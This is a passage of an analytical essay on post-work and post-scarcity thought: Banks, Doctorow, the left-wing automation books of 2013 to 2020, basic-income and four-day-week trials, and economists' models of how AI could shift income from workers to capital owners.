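Banks only outlined how the Culture was founded. People on ships and space habitats broke away from the states and companies that controlled them. He thought this would be easier in space than on a planet, where an army can surround a rebel town. A habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient anyway, and a ruler who attacks it may destroy what he wants to keep. Banks added that the rulers have to defeat every revolt, because the rebels need to win only once.

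That is too neat, because rebels who have won can lose later, and a ruler with loyal AIs could watch a habitat more closely than any army has watched a town. It also offers nothing to people who live on a planet. Banks admitted that the real founding was harder than he had room to tell, and he told Roberts that he had never worked out the Culture's history. He suspected that humans could not get there without changing their genes, and said that if he were a betting man he would side with the cynics. Le Guin's anarchists also get their society by leaving. The rulers of the rich planet Urras let them have its moon, Anarres, to be rid of them, and the World Socialist Movement points out that Anarres then serves Urras as a mining colony.

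Doctorow's *Walkaway* (2017) starts much nearer the present, in Ontario around the middle of this century. According to his interview with Kirkus Reviews, synthetic biology has produced enough food for everyone, but machines have taken all the jobs. The rich keep other goods scarce on purpose, according to proto.life's *Makers of the World, Unite* (2017). The P2P Foundation's review *Cory Doctorow (2017). Walkaway* describes the opening scene as a "communist party", a rave in an abandoned furniture factory where the guests start up the machines and make beds and shelves.

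Doctorow summarised the rest for the bookseller Powell's. People whom automation has made surplus use stolen code and other people's waste to build on poisoned land. They live there in what he called a "Fully Automated Leisure Communist society", his variation on a slogan that Aaron Bastani soon afterwards turned into a book. If the landowners come to claim the land, the walkaways leave and build again elsewhere, since waste, code and toxic dumps are plentiful.

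The novel also deals with how to reward work. The walkaways run an inn where software lists the jobs that need doing and anyone can take one. A newcomer wants to rank people by how much they contribute. Limpopo, who has done more of the work than anyone, opposes him and eventually leaves the inn. Whuffie, the reputation score Amodei mentioned, comes from Doctorow's first novel, but by 2017 he had written a heroine who would rather start again with nothing than be scored.

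Of the three writers, Doctorow comes closest to explaining how people could get from the present to a good future, but he only covers the beginning. Walking away leaves the owners with the power stations, the chip factories and the hospitals. In the novel, the rich put up with the walkaways until walkaway scientists learn to copy a person's mind into a computer, and then the rich attack.

### What technology founders take from Banks

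The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan collected what the heads of technology companies have said about Banks. Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in 2018, and his family office is registered as Excession, the title of a Banks novel. Jeff Bezos named Banks a personal favourite. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* (1988) for his reading list in 2015, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the Culture series the best picture of the future after human-level AI. The article's abstract also lists Sam Altman, but the article itself cites only commentators who connect him with Banks.

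These admirers leave out most of the politics, and Boucher and McAvan think the omission suits them. AI companies expect upheaval and lost jobs first and plenty later, and a famous utopia makes the upheaval seem justified. Boucher and McAvan see the model for this in Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does terrible things for the sake of a better result. They quote no founder who mentions Special Circumstances, so this part is a guess about how such readers think. They also blame Banks for the omission, because a society managed by superintelligences has little need of politics. That argument overlooks the Culture's referendums, including the one that split it over a war.

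Amodei's use of *The Player of Games* is stronger evidence of selective reading. In the novel, a citizen of the Culture beats a cruel emperor at the game that decides who rules, and Amodei takes this as a sign that the Culture's values win. He does not mention that the Minds manipulated the hero into going to play, or that the emperor dies when a disguised Culture drone reflects a gunshot.

Musk has taken the idea furthest. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*, reported that he predicted the end of money just as the SpaceX flotation made him the first trillionaire, and that he expects a "universal high income". In July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he gave the date for the end of money as 2036. Zanny Minton Beddoes asked him whether he would sell his robots or keep them and sell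 what they made. He answered that it would be vain to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. When she reminded him of his old fear that humans would become the AI's pet Labradors, he said that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". He seems not to mind the comparison with pets, which Banks's critics raise as an objection.

Bellofiore and Vertova write that Musk "takes the Minds and leaves the Culture". They point out that the world can already grow enough food for everybody, yet people still starve because producing a thing does not give anyone the right to it. They also cite his remark that what his wealth really gives him is control over the direction of his companies. If so, he could keep most of his power in a world where nobody needed money for food.

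The free-market Adam Smith Institute replies, in *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*, that the critics have misread Banks. But in Banks's essay, the ships and habitats break away from governments and companies while life in space is still a struggle, and plenty comes later, to people who already depend on one another and hold things in common. Musk expects plenty to come first, from companies he controls, and he could fairly say that somebody has to build the machines before anyone can share what they make.

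## The post-work books of 2013 to 2020 and the trials that followed

Doctorow's walkaways leave the machines to their owners. In the same decade, a group of left-wing writers in Britain and North America wanted to take the machines over and use them to shorten the working week. Most held the post-work view that politics should aim for far less paid work rather than full employment. Researchers have since run trials of two of their demands, a basic income and a shorter week.

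### Four demands

In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, then young academics in Britain, published a short manifesto, *#Accelerate*. They wrote that Keynes had forecast a three-hour working day, but that people instead got work that spread into their home lives and slightly better gadgets. They wanted the left to take over the tools of big business, such as its logistics networks and economic models, and cited Chile's Project Cybersyn as an example.

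Their programme followed two years later in *Inventing the Future*, which demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. According to *Technological utopias nuts and bolts* (2016), a critical review in The Pensive Quill, they wrote it partly out of frustration with the Occupy protests. They thought such movements practised "folk politics", which preferred the local and personal to any plan for the whole economy. The British Marxist journal International Socialism thought they had outlined the problems well, and saw folk politics as pessimistic about winning most people over to anti-capitalism.

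They used "full automation" to mean automating as much work as possible, which they knew would not be all of it. They cited estimates that machines could take over between 47% and 80% of existing jobs within two decades. They wanted people to keep doing some care work for moral reasons, and they thought machines were bad at creative work and at anything that depends on knowledge people can't put into words. The shorter week would begin with a three-day weekend. The basic income had to be enough to live on, go to everyone, and supplement the welfare state rather than replace it. They listed possible sources of funding, including taxes on wealth and carbon, but did not name an amount.

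The fourth demand is the least familiar. ZNetwork's *Workless utopias and the return of the future* explains that Srnicek and Williams traced the work ethic to a religious idea that suffering gives life meaning. In *Towards a Post-Work World*, his slides for a talk in London, Srnicek (2017) put the demand more positively as "an ethic of play".

They meant the demands to reinforce one another. For example, a night cleaner who receives enough to live on can turn the job down, so the employer must either pay more or buy a machine. If the employer buys the machine, there is less work to do, which makes a shorter week easier and a basic income more necessary. If everyone works fewer hours, labour is scarcer and workers can bargain harder. None of this helps much with housework, so the programme also called for less unwaged work. It called for open borders as well (Socialist Standard, 2017).

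Srnicek and Williams modelled their plan for the transition on the Mont Pelerin Society, which Hayek founded in 1947. Its members spent about thirty years building think tanks and winning over journalists before governments took up their free-market ideas. Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to do something similar, alongside unions and parties. The plan's weakness is that a thirty-year campaign could easily finish after advanced AI arrives.

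The post-work books were vague about ownership. A decade later, in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, asked Williams how left-wing full automation would work. Williams answered that the people would have to control the technology, "presumably via the state or a supranational institution". Kayser-Bril pointed out that this is less radical than it sounds, since European states controlled radio and television from the 1920s until the late 1980s.

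Srnicek and Williams expected machines to take low-skilled jobs first, but the order so far has been close to the reverse. The P2P Foundation's *Postcapitalism and a World Without Work* lists the book's predictions, including a growing population of poor city-dwellers whose low-skilled, low-wage jobs have been automated. By late 2026 AI was writing software and proving new theorems, while people still cleaned hotel rooms. Their estimate of how much work machines could take over in total, however, looks more plausible than it did in 2015.

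### Four futures and one supermarket

In *Four futures*, Peter Frase (2016), an editor at the American socialist magazine Jacobin, considered several possible futures. He assumed for the sake of argument that machines could do all the work of production, and asked what else would determine how people lived. He settled on whether climate change and other ecological limits leave enough for everyone, and whether a small class keeps control of what there is.

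| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: people take what they need and do what they like. | Rentism: owners of patents and copyrights charge for using the machines. |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism: people share out limited resources fairly. | Exterminism: the rich hoard what there is and no longer need the poor. |

Rentism is the most useful of the four for thinking about AI. Frase imagined that everyone has a replicator, the machine in *Star Trek* that makes any object on request, but must pay a licence fee for each pattern. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, uses 3D printers as a more familiar example. The few jobs left would be in inventing patterns, advertising them, suing people who copied them and guarding the owners. People without wages couldn't pay licence fees, so Frase suggested that the owners might tax themselves to give everyone a guaranteed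 income. If so, a basic income is compatible with his second-worst future as well as his best one, and winning it would not settle who owns the machines.

His socialism combines equal incomes with prices. He described how Los Angeles used sensors to adjust parking prices so that a few spaces stayed free on each street. He argued that charging for scarce things would be a fair way to ration them if everyone had the same income. He developed his communism less, borrowing Doctorow's Whuffie to argue that people would still compete for esteem but saying little about an ordinary week. PopMatters' review, *Four Futures*, criticised him for sketching all four worlds too broadly and briefly. Ramapo College's *Four Futures* responds to such criticism that he meant to raise questions and denied having answers. That defence is fair, but it means the book mainly classifies visions and does little to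 develop one.

Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski relied far less on technology. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), their main example of planning inside a company is Walmart, whose departments do not trade with one another. Managers plan the whole chain, and the company shares its shops' sales figures with suppliers so that they can plan too. This prevents waste. If each shop, warehouse and factory sees only the orders from the next link, a small rise in sales leads the shop to order a little extra, the warehouse to order more on top, and the factory to make far too much.

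Their counter-example was Sears, an American chain whose chairman, Eddie Lampert, split it into more than thirty competing units from 2008. The units fought over advertising space and charged one another for services, and Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sears was already losing customers to Walmart and Lampert spent little on the shops.

Phillips and Rozworski also compared the size of Walmart's economy with Sweden's or Switzerland's. Walmart's sales were about $500 billion a year at the time, but most of that went to suppliers, and the part comparable to a country's national income was at most a quarter of the total. Walmart is still a very big planned system. Phillips and Rozworski did not think a government could simply nationalise it and call the result socialism. Workers and customers would have to decide what the plan was for, and the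 book has little on how they would do it. Since the planning it describes ran on ordinary computers, nothing that has happened to AI since 2019 undermines the argument, and better forecasting helps it a little.

### Luxury for everyone

Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, popularised post-work ideas, mainly through the slogan "fully automated luxury communism". In a 2015 Guardian interview, quoted in Truthdig's *So-Called Luxury Communists Envision a Post-Work Society Ahead*, he called for "a 10- or 12-hour working week", a guaranteed social wage and guaranteed housing. His book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* appeared in 2019. An extract, *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist* (Bastani, 2020), claims Marx as the founder of the idea.

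The book's argument starts from the fact that once someone has written a song or a program, another copy costs almost nothing. Bastani thought energy would soon become similarly cheap through solar power, labour through robots and AI, food through meat grown from cells, and minerals through asteroid mining. He called this extreme supply, and expected a system that relies on selling things at a profit to fail when things cost almost nothing to make. This is Marx's argument from the "Fragment on Machines" applied to newer technology, and it has the same weakness. Companies have long charged for things that are cheap to copy, and Frase's rentism describes a whole economy that runs that way.

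AI does not fit the pattern well either. A song costs nothing to replay, but every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. The price of a given answer has dropped quickly, yet the companies that own the data centres still decide who gets the best models and at what price. Of Bastani's other technologies, solar power has become as cheap as he hoped, but nobody mines asteroids and meat grown from cells is still rare.

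Bastani's programme was much more modest than the technology he envisioned. A New Statesman review on Penguin Random House's page for *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* lists worker-owned businesses, people's banks, planet taxes and universal basic services. Basic services are free at the point of use, like Britain's National Health Service, and Bastani wanted to extend the principle to housing, transport and information. He drew on a 2017 University College London report, which put the cost of a first version of these services in Britain at about £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of national income. A basic income of £100 a week for Britain's roughly 53 million adults would cost about £275 billion a year before any savings on other benefits.

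So basic services are a cheap way to protect people who lose their wages, partly because the report's version was small. It included free local buses, basic phone and internet access, new rent-free social homes, and free meals only for the households most short of food. That is far from the luxury society in the title.

Theory, Culture & Society's *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, an academic review, finds that Bastani lacked a theory of power and class struggle. He wanted to win elections and proposed some first steps, such as councils spending their budgets with local cooperatives, but he did not explain why the owners of the new machines would let an elected government take the gains. Precariat Musings' *A rosy vision of how the AI revolution plays out*, a blog post that retells Bastani's story for the age of chatbots, suggests a reason. Governments could ignore redundant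 factory workers, but AI threatens the jobs of teachers, civil servants and office managers, who pay much of the tax and do much of the spending. If they all felt insecure at once, the rich might find it cheaper to share. This is a guess, but it explains why the reversed order of automation could matter politically.

### Weak growth or clever machines

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav agreed with the post-work writers that there were too few good jobs, but he blamed slowing output growth rather than faster automation. An industry's employment grows at roughly the growth rate of its output minus the growth rate of its output per worker. If output per worker rises by 3% a year and output rises by 5%, the industry adds about 2% more jobs a year. If output growth falls to 1%, the industry loses about 2% of its jobs a year, even though the machines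 are improving no faster than before.

Benanav thought the second case described manufacturing since the 1970s. Too many countries had built factories to supply the same world markets, so prices and profits fell and firms invested less. Services could not drive growth as manufacturing had, because output per worker rises slowly in them. Most people who lost factory jobs could not afford to stay unemployed, so they took insecure, badly paid work. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, he argued, output per worker should have been rising fast, but in the 2010s it grew unusually slowly. He noted that predictions of mass automation had returned every few decades, as in the 1960s, whenever work was hard to find.

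Benanav's account of the years before 2020 is convincing. Srnicek and Williams were closer to it than the dispute suggests, since the P2P Foundation's list of their predictions includes growth too slow to make replacement jobs likely. But Benanav's explanation of past job losses doesn't show what would happen if advanced AI could do most work, which would be a new situation. He also argued that people could share out the necessary work and guarantee everyone the basics with existing technology, a conclusion that doesn't depend on who was right about the past. He was wary of basic income because it would leave owners in control of investment, which they could withhold from any government they disliked. He has since published a detailed plan of his own.

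Kayser-Bril used a similar test against generative AI, which at first seems "the perfect match" for the demand for full automation. He argued that it could not replace people on any meaningful scale, and cited European figures in which productivity had grown steadily up to 2020 and fallen since. His second objection, which he said Williams shared, was that the AI industry is primarily a financial enterprise and that no one can separate any productivity gains from the harms that come with them. He concluded that if left-wing parties pushed for public ownership, they might find they had acquired something closer to nuclear waste than to nuclear energy.

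The first objection is weaker in late 2026 than when he made it, because AI systems now finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The pandemic and the energy crisis also affected the productivity figures. But job losses are still small. Mureithi's *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (2026) cites a count of 87,000 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and May 2026. American employers normally dismiss about 1.7 million people a month, so this is about 1% of dismissals over those five months. The count leaves out people whom firms never hired. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from Equitable Growth, a progressive research group in Washington, calls the pace and size of the losses uncertain.

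The parties have mostly been cautious. Kayser-Bril found that Germany's Social Democrats promised in 2024 to turn digital productivity gains into shorter hours, then dropped the phrase in 2025. Die Linke, further left, put its call to share the benefits of AI fairly at the end of a 60-page manifesto. A Die Linke politician told him the party had concentrated on algorithmic discrimination and surveillance because voters found those more tangible.

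### Cash trials

The most thorough American trial of a basic income began in November 2020. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* reports that $24 million of the nearly $40 million paid out came from OpenAI, through a non-profit called OpenResearch, so a company that builds AI helped fund a test of one proposed remedy for its effects.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in which two non-profit organisations enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, from households with an average income of about $29,900. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000, the comparison group, received $50 a month to keep them in the study. The researchers used surveys, state earnings records and a phone app in which participants logged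 how they spent the day. Near the end of the trial, 96% answered the main survey.

Compared with the $50 group, people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. Their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, and their individual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. The two groups' payments differed by $11,400 a year, so each extra dollar reduced the recipient's other income by about 16 cents and the whole household's by about 28 cents. The $1,000 group spent most of the freed time on leisure, and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare or on improving their skills. They reported feeling better than the $50 group in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

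Opponents of basic income can cite the fall in work, and supporters can reply that it was small. A post-work writer should welcome the fall, because working less was the aim. Vivalt and colleagues come close to this view when they write that recipients' choices showed how highly they value time away from work.

The result fits less well with the idea that a basic income lets people hold out for better jobs. The researchers asked in detail about conditions at work and found no improvement, and they could rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. But Srnicek and Williams's night cleaner has bargaining power because every other cleaner can refuse the job too. In the trial, an employer could hire one of the many people nearby who received nothing. The trial shows that money alone does not get an individual a better job, but it does not show what would happen if everyone received the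 money.

American cities and charities have run many smaller programmes, more than 250 in a decade according to Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). Vivalt and colleagues summarise three of the programmes in the table. The Atlanta figures come from Mureithi's *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots* (2026), on the website of a network that campaigns for basic income.

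| Programme | Payment | Effect on paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $400 a month, November 2020 to August 2021 | No significant effect |
| Baby's First Years, four cities | $333 a month for six years, to new mothers | No effect on mothers' employment |
| Atlanta | $500 a month, 300 people | Employment rate unchanged |
| Compton, California | About $450 a month for two years | Moderate fall in income other than the payments |
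| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month for three years | One to two hours less a week |

Bigger payments seem to reduce work more, as economists would expect. Small trials can also miss small effects, because among 300 people chance alone can move the employment rate by several points.

Newer evidence comes from five trials of a negative income tax that governments in the United States and Canada ran in the 1970s. A household with no earnings received a guaranteed sum, and the government withdrew part of it for each dollar the household earned. Dolan (2026), in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, reports on a re-analysis for two-parent families by the economists Chris Riddell and W. Craig Riddell. They digitised paper records in Winnipeg, which enlarged that sample by 65% to 821 couples. In New Jersey, where the original researchers had discarded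 about half of the 1,357 families, the Riddells went back to the public data. They found that the payments had cut working hours far more than in textbook accounts. They also found that couples were happier with their marriages and that there was no surge in divorce. The earlier finding of such a surge had done most to turn Congress against the policy.

These larger cuts are consistent with the OpenResearch figures. If the government withdraws 50 cents for every dollar a family earns, an extra hour's work pays half as much, which gives families a reason to work less beyond the payment itself. An unconditional payment doesn't shrink as earnings rise. For post-work writers, this implies that the design of the payment matters about as much as its size.

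In poor countries, by contrast, unconditional cash has led recipients to work more. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) reprints the summary of an analysis that found this by pooling 115 studies of 72 programmes. A likely reason is that a very poor family often lacks the money for a sewing machine or a goat, and can earn more once it has one.

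### Shorter weeks

The largest study of the four-day week appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. The sociologists Wen Fan and Juliet Schor and two colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. Staff were to work 80% of their usual hours for full pay (Dolan 2025, *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*). Before starting, each company had about eight weeks to cut time-wasting activities such as unnecessary meetings (Scientific American, *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*). The researchers also surveyed employees at 12 companies that had shown interest but did not go ahead, for comparison.

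Hours fell by an average of about five a week, a little over half of the promised free day. After six months, according to the Jerusalem Post, burnout had fallen from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, and job satisfaction had risen from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale from 0 to 10. Mental and physical health also improved, and none of the four measures improved at the comparison companies. The improvements were largest among employees whose hours fell the most. They were still there after twelve months, and about 90% of the companies kept the shorter week.

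The study has two main weaknesses. The companies volunteered, so they were probably the ones for which a shorter week was easiest, and most were office-based. Employees also rated their own well-being and had an interest in keeping the shorter week. The researchers did not analyse company-wide output. Still, *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of studies in which hours fell and pay did not, found no significant negative results, although one study recorded slightly worse self-reported health among manual workers.

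The benefit of a four-day week depends on whether people actually work fewer hours. Fleming's *Reduce or compress?* (2026) uses British survey data to compare shorter four-day weeks with compressed ones, in which people fit their old hours into fewer days. People did well on the shorter weeks, while women on compressed weeks reported lower well-being unless they had a lot of control over their schedules. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) describes a company whose four-day week turned into a compressed one. Some employees worked longer from Monday to Thursday, others worked secretly on Fridays, and the chief executive dropped the four-day requirement after signs of burnout. Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?* reports that a new EU-funded project, Four4All, plans to study failed experiments like this one, as well as workplace safety and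 a large manufacturer.

### Trials in an economy that still needs workers

The four-day trials tested a different bargain from the one in the post-work books. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, the protocol for a British study, describes the model as 100–80–100, meaning full pay for 80% of the hours and full output. Employees made up for the day off by wasting less time, whereas in the books machines take over the work. Employers have a reason to offer the first bargain if they hope to attract and keep good staff. They have much less reason to offer the second when machines can do most of the staff's work, so law or ownership would have to secure it. A cut of five hours is also weak evidence about a cut from about 39 hours to Bastani's 12.

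The OpenResearch participants chose to work a little less in an economy full of jobs, a choice that automation would remove. Their individual incomes averaged about $21,200 before the trial, and the $12,000 a year it paid would replace less than three-fifths of that. A low-paid worker who lost all their earnings to automation would still be much poorer, and a well-paid one would lose even more. People may also feel differently about not working when their neighbours don't work either, as Srnicek and Williams hoped, but a trial that pays a few people chosen by lottery while their neighbours keep working cannot test this.

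The money in a trial also comes from outside the group being studied, while a national programme would have to raise it through taxes. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost around $3.2 trillion a year, roughly three-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. Most of that revenue comes from taxes on pay, which would shrink as machines replaced workers, so the government would have to tax the machines' owners instead. Vivalt and colleagues say that a programme at that scale would need separate study of its effects on the wider economy, which could include higher rents and higher wages for unpleasant jobs.

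A scheme in Malawi comes closer to testing a whole economy. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) reports that the charity GiveDirectly is paying up to 230,000 adults in two districts about $700 each, roughly a year's output per person. The economist Dennis Egger, who has studied the charity's programmes, estimates that each dollar creates about $2.50 of local activity over thirty months, with little effect on prices. But the donors live abroad, so no one in the districts is taxed to fund the payments, and the money creates work because there is so much left to do there. Alaska pays all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but in 2019 it was only $1,606, too little to live on.

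## Economists and AI companies on who would capture the gains, 2017 to 2026

The owners of the machines would have to fund most of a national basic income, so its size depends on their share of the country's income. Economists have a formula for that share but disagree about one number in it. The remedies they propose range from compensating people who lose out to a worldwide tax on wealth. OpenAI and Anthropic also proposed remedies in 2026.

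### How easily machines replace people

The disputed number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms use machines in place of workers. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, explains it by supposing that wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, perhaps because every machine needs an operator, it is 0.5. The formula is:

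capital's share ÷ labour's share = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings, computers and software) and L is the amount of labour. K/L is capital per worker, with today's level set to 1 for simplicity. At that level, a is capital's share of income, and s is the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose capital's share today is 40%, so a is 0.4, and capital per worker then rises 100-fold. If s is 2, the exponent is 1/2, and 100 raised to that power is 10. Multiplying by 0.4/0.6 gives 6.7, so owners receive 6.7 for every 1 that workers receive, or about 87% of the total. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and 100 raised to that power is 0.01. Owners then receive 0.0067 for every 1 that workers receive, or under 1% of the total.

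*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) uses oases in a desert to explain how people could own a hundred times as much capital and earn almost nothing from it. Each owner gains by digging another oasis, but when they all dig, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, and water buyers benefit. Machines that need human operators behave like this, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. If robots can operate other robots, the hundredth robot is still useful, and the owners keep earning income from their robots.

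The model behind the formula also shows what happens to incomes when capital per worker rises 100-fold.

| Elasticity (s) | Capital's share | A worker's pay | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.7 times as high | Falls by 97% |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 87% | 4.6 times as high | 46 times as high |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 98.5% | Unchanged | 100 times as high |

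At an elasticity of 1, the shares stay the same whatever the technology. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this as a built-in feature of the early growth models. At an elasticity of 2, workers earn more than at 0.5, even though their share has collapsed. Pay doesn't fall in any row because the table only covers adding more machines of existing kinds.

AI also takes over tasks that people do now, which raises a in the formula. If a jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 before anyone has built more machines, output stays the same and pay falls by two-thirds, as in the example firm that cut its wage bill from 60 to 20. With s at 2, capital per worker would then have to grow about twelvefold to restore pay to its old level. Whether workers end up poorer in absolute terms depends on how fast AI takes over tasks compared with how fast people build machines.

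Most estimates of s for the United States are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital does not replace labour easily there. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls the number contested and perhaps too unstable to measure at all. The estimates also come from decades in which nearly every machine needed people to work with it. Trammell and Patel accept the estimates for the past but think advanced AI will push s above 1.

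### Compensate, steer or tax

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz found that under plausible conditions a government could compensate the people AI harms by using taxes that do not distort anyone's decisions. For example, if a new data centre doubles the price of the field next to it, the government can tax some of the gain without giving the farmer a reason to behave differently. According to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute, the winners would compensate the losers in an ideal world where everyone had perfect insurance. No insurer sells cover against the disappearance of a profession, so in practice compensation depends on a government that is willing to tax the winners. Gioino (2026) reported that Stiglitz expects workers to bear the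 cost of a displacement that no existing institution can manage.

A government could also try to influence which machines companies build. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests taxing labour less, judging public research grants by their likely effect on workers, and giving workers' councils a say in new technology. He contrasts driverless vehicles, which could remove millions of jobs, with devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks step by step.

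Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, are the best-known advocates of steering. With David Autor, they set a stricter test in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They sort new technology into five categories and find that only technology that creates new tasks for people is clearly good for workers. Korinek's step-by-step device is probably "expertise-leveling", because it helps a beginner do an expert's job but also makes the expert's training worth less.

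Trammell and Patel think steering is hopeless in the long run. They argue that if the economy keeps growing and workers keep a steady share of it, wages must rise without limit, until any machine that can do the whole job is cheaper than the worker. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, partly agree. In their model, the benefits of steering grow at first as technology devalues labour, then decline past a critical point, when policy should shift towards redistribution. Steering would therefore gain time, though a government may not know when it has reached that point. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* still favours steering. It rejects basic income and Alaska-style dividends as the main answer, and calls for new jobs to replace the ones AI removes.

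Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcast host, start by assuming that labour is no longer necessary. They think the French economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to argue that the wealth of the rich had always tended to grow faster than everyone else's, but that AI will make it do so. Stocks are the capital most likely to gain from automation, and the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of household stocks while the poorest half own 1%. The poorer half's main asset is often a house, which is of little use in automated production. They estimate that if everyone had the same tax rate and earned the same return on savings, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person has all the income. The United States is at 0.42 now, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63. But the rich save more, and they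 can buy into private AI companies that ordinary savers can't, so the gap would keep widening.

They propose a steep, progressive tax on capital in every country at once. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because about half of what people leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer, and taxing that money does less to discourage saving. They don't think taxes on land and natural resources would be enough, since land and resources earn only about 5% of world income.

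The tax has to be global because AI would make capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment into the other. If she earns 5% a year and reinvests it, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. If she earns 100% a year from robots that build robots, that takes about seven months. Today a tax haven can't attract much industry because it has too few workers, but a robot factory doesn't need any. A country that refused to join the tax could also grow fast enough to threaten the countries trying to punish it. Patel wrote that he and Trammell did not see an obvious solution to the problem of inequality.

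Trammell and Patel come close to socialism. If the aim were only to share income, they write, a society might as well "go fully communist", with the state owning all capital and dividing the proceeds equally. In a footnote they add that this economy would not need central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could compete with each other and respond to local prices while the state owned everything. This is a possible answer to Hayek that Cockshott and Cottrell did not have. Trammell and Patel prefer to spread private ownership because it would also spread power.

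Albrecht replied that a rising capital share need not approach 100%. Owners keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation plus the 3–5% a year that savers want for postponing spending. Fast progress raises depreciation by making last year's chips obsolete, so capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%. That would still be a huge change, but workers would have wages worth protecting.

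He also argued that a tax on capital would hurt those workers, which is a more serious problem for the left. The model behind the table supports him. With s at 2 and capital per worker at 100, a tax that required each machine to earn about 3% more to be worth owning would lead owners to let capital per worker shrink to 64, and pay would fall by 17%. Giving workers all the revenue would recover only about four-fifths of their loss. With s at 0.5, the tax would hardly affect pay. The AI that makes a tax on capital seem necessary therefore also makes it more harmful to anyone who still has a job.

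This result assumes that savers withdraw their money whenever their return dips slightly, which could take decades. It is also much weaker if AI companies earn monopoly profits, as in Peter Frase's "rentism", because taxing those profits raises money without making the machines less worth building. Once nobody depends on wages, the tax can't do harm by lowering them.

Other critics doubt the political assumptions. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson found it contradictory to imagine AI that does everything alongside property laws that stay the same. Trammell and Patel hope that people without economic value could still keep some power, because many of them would be able to cause destruction. One reader replied that this would give a government run largely by machines a reason to see its population as a threat.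 The reader's argument is stronger, and this is a weak point in an essay about keeping power widely shared.

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories called for institutions that would steer AI to complement people, but named no tax, fund or law. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Korinek among the organisers and Acemoglu among the supporters. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Fortune (2026), and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. Economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs, however. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, in which eight expected no net change in jobs, five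 expected losses and three expected growth.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic would share

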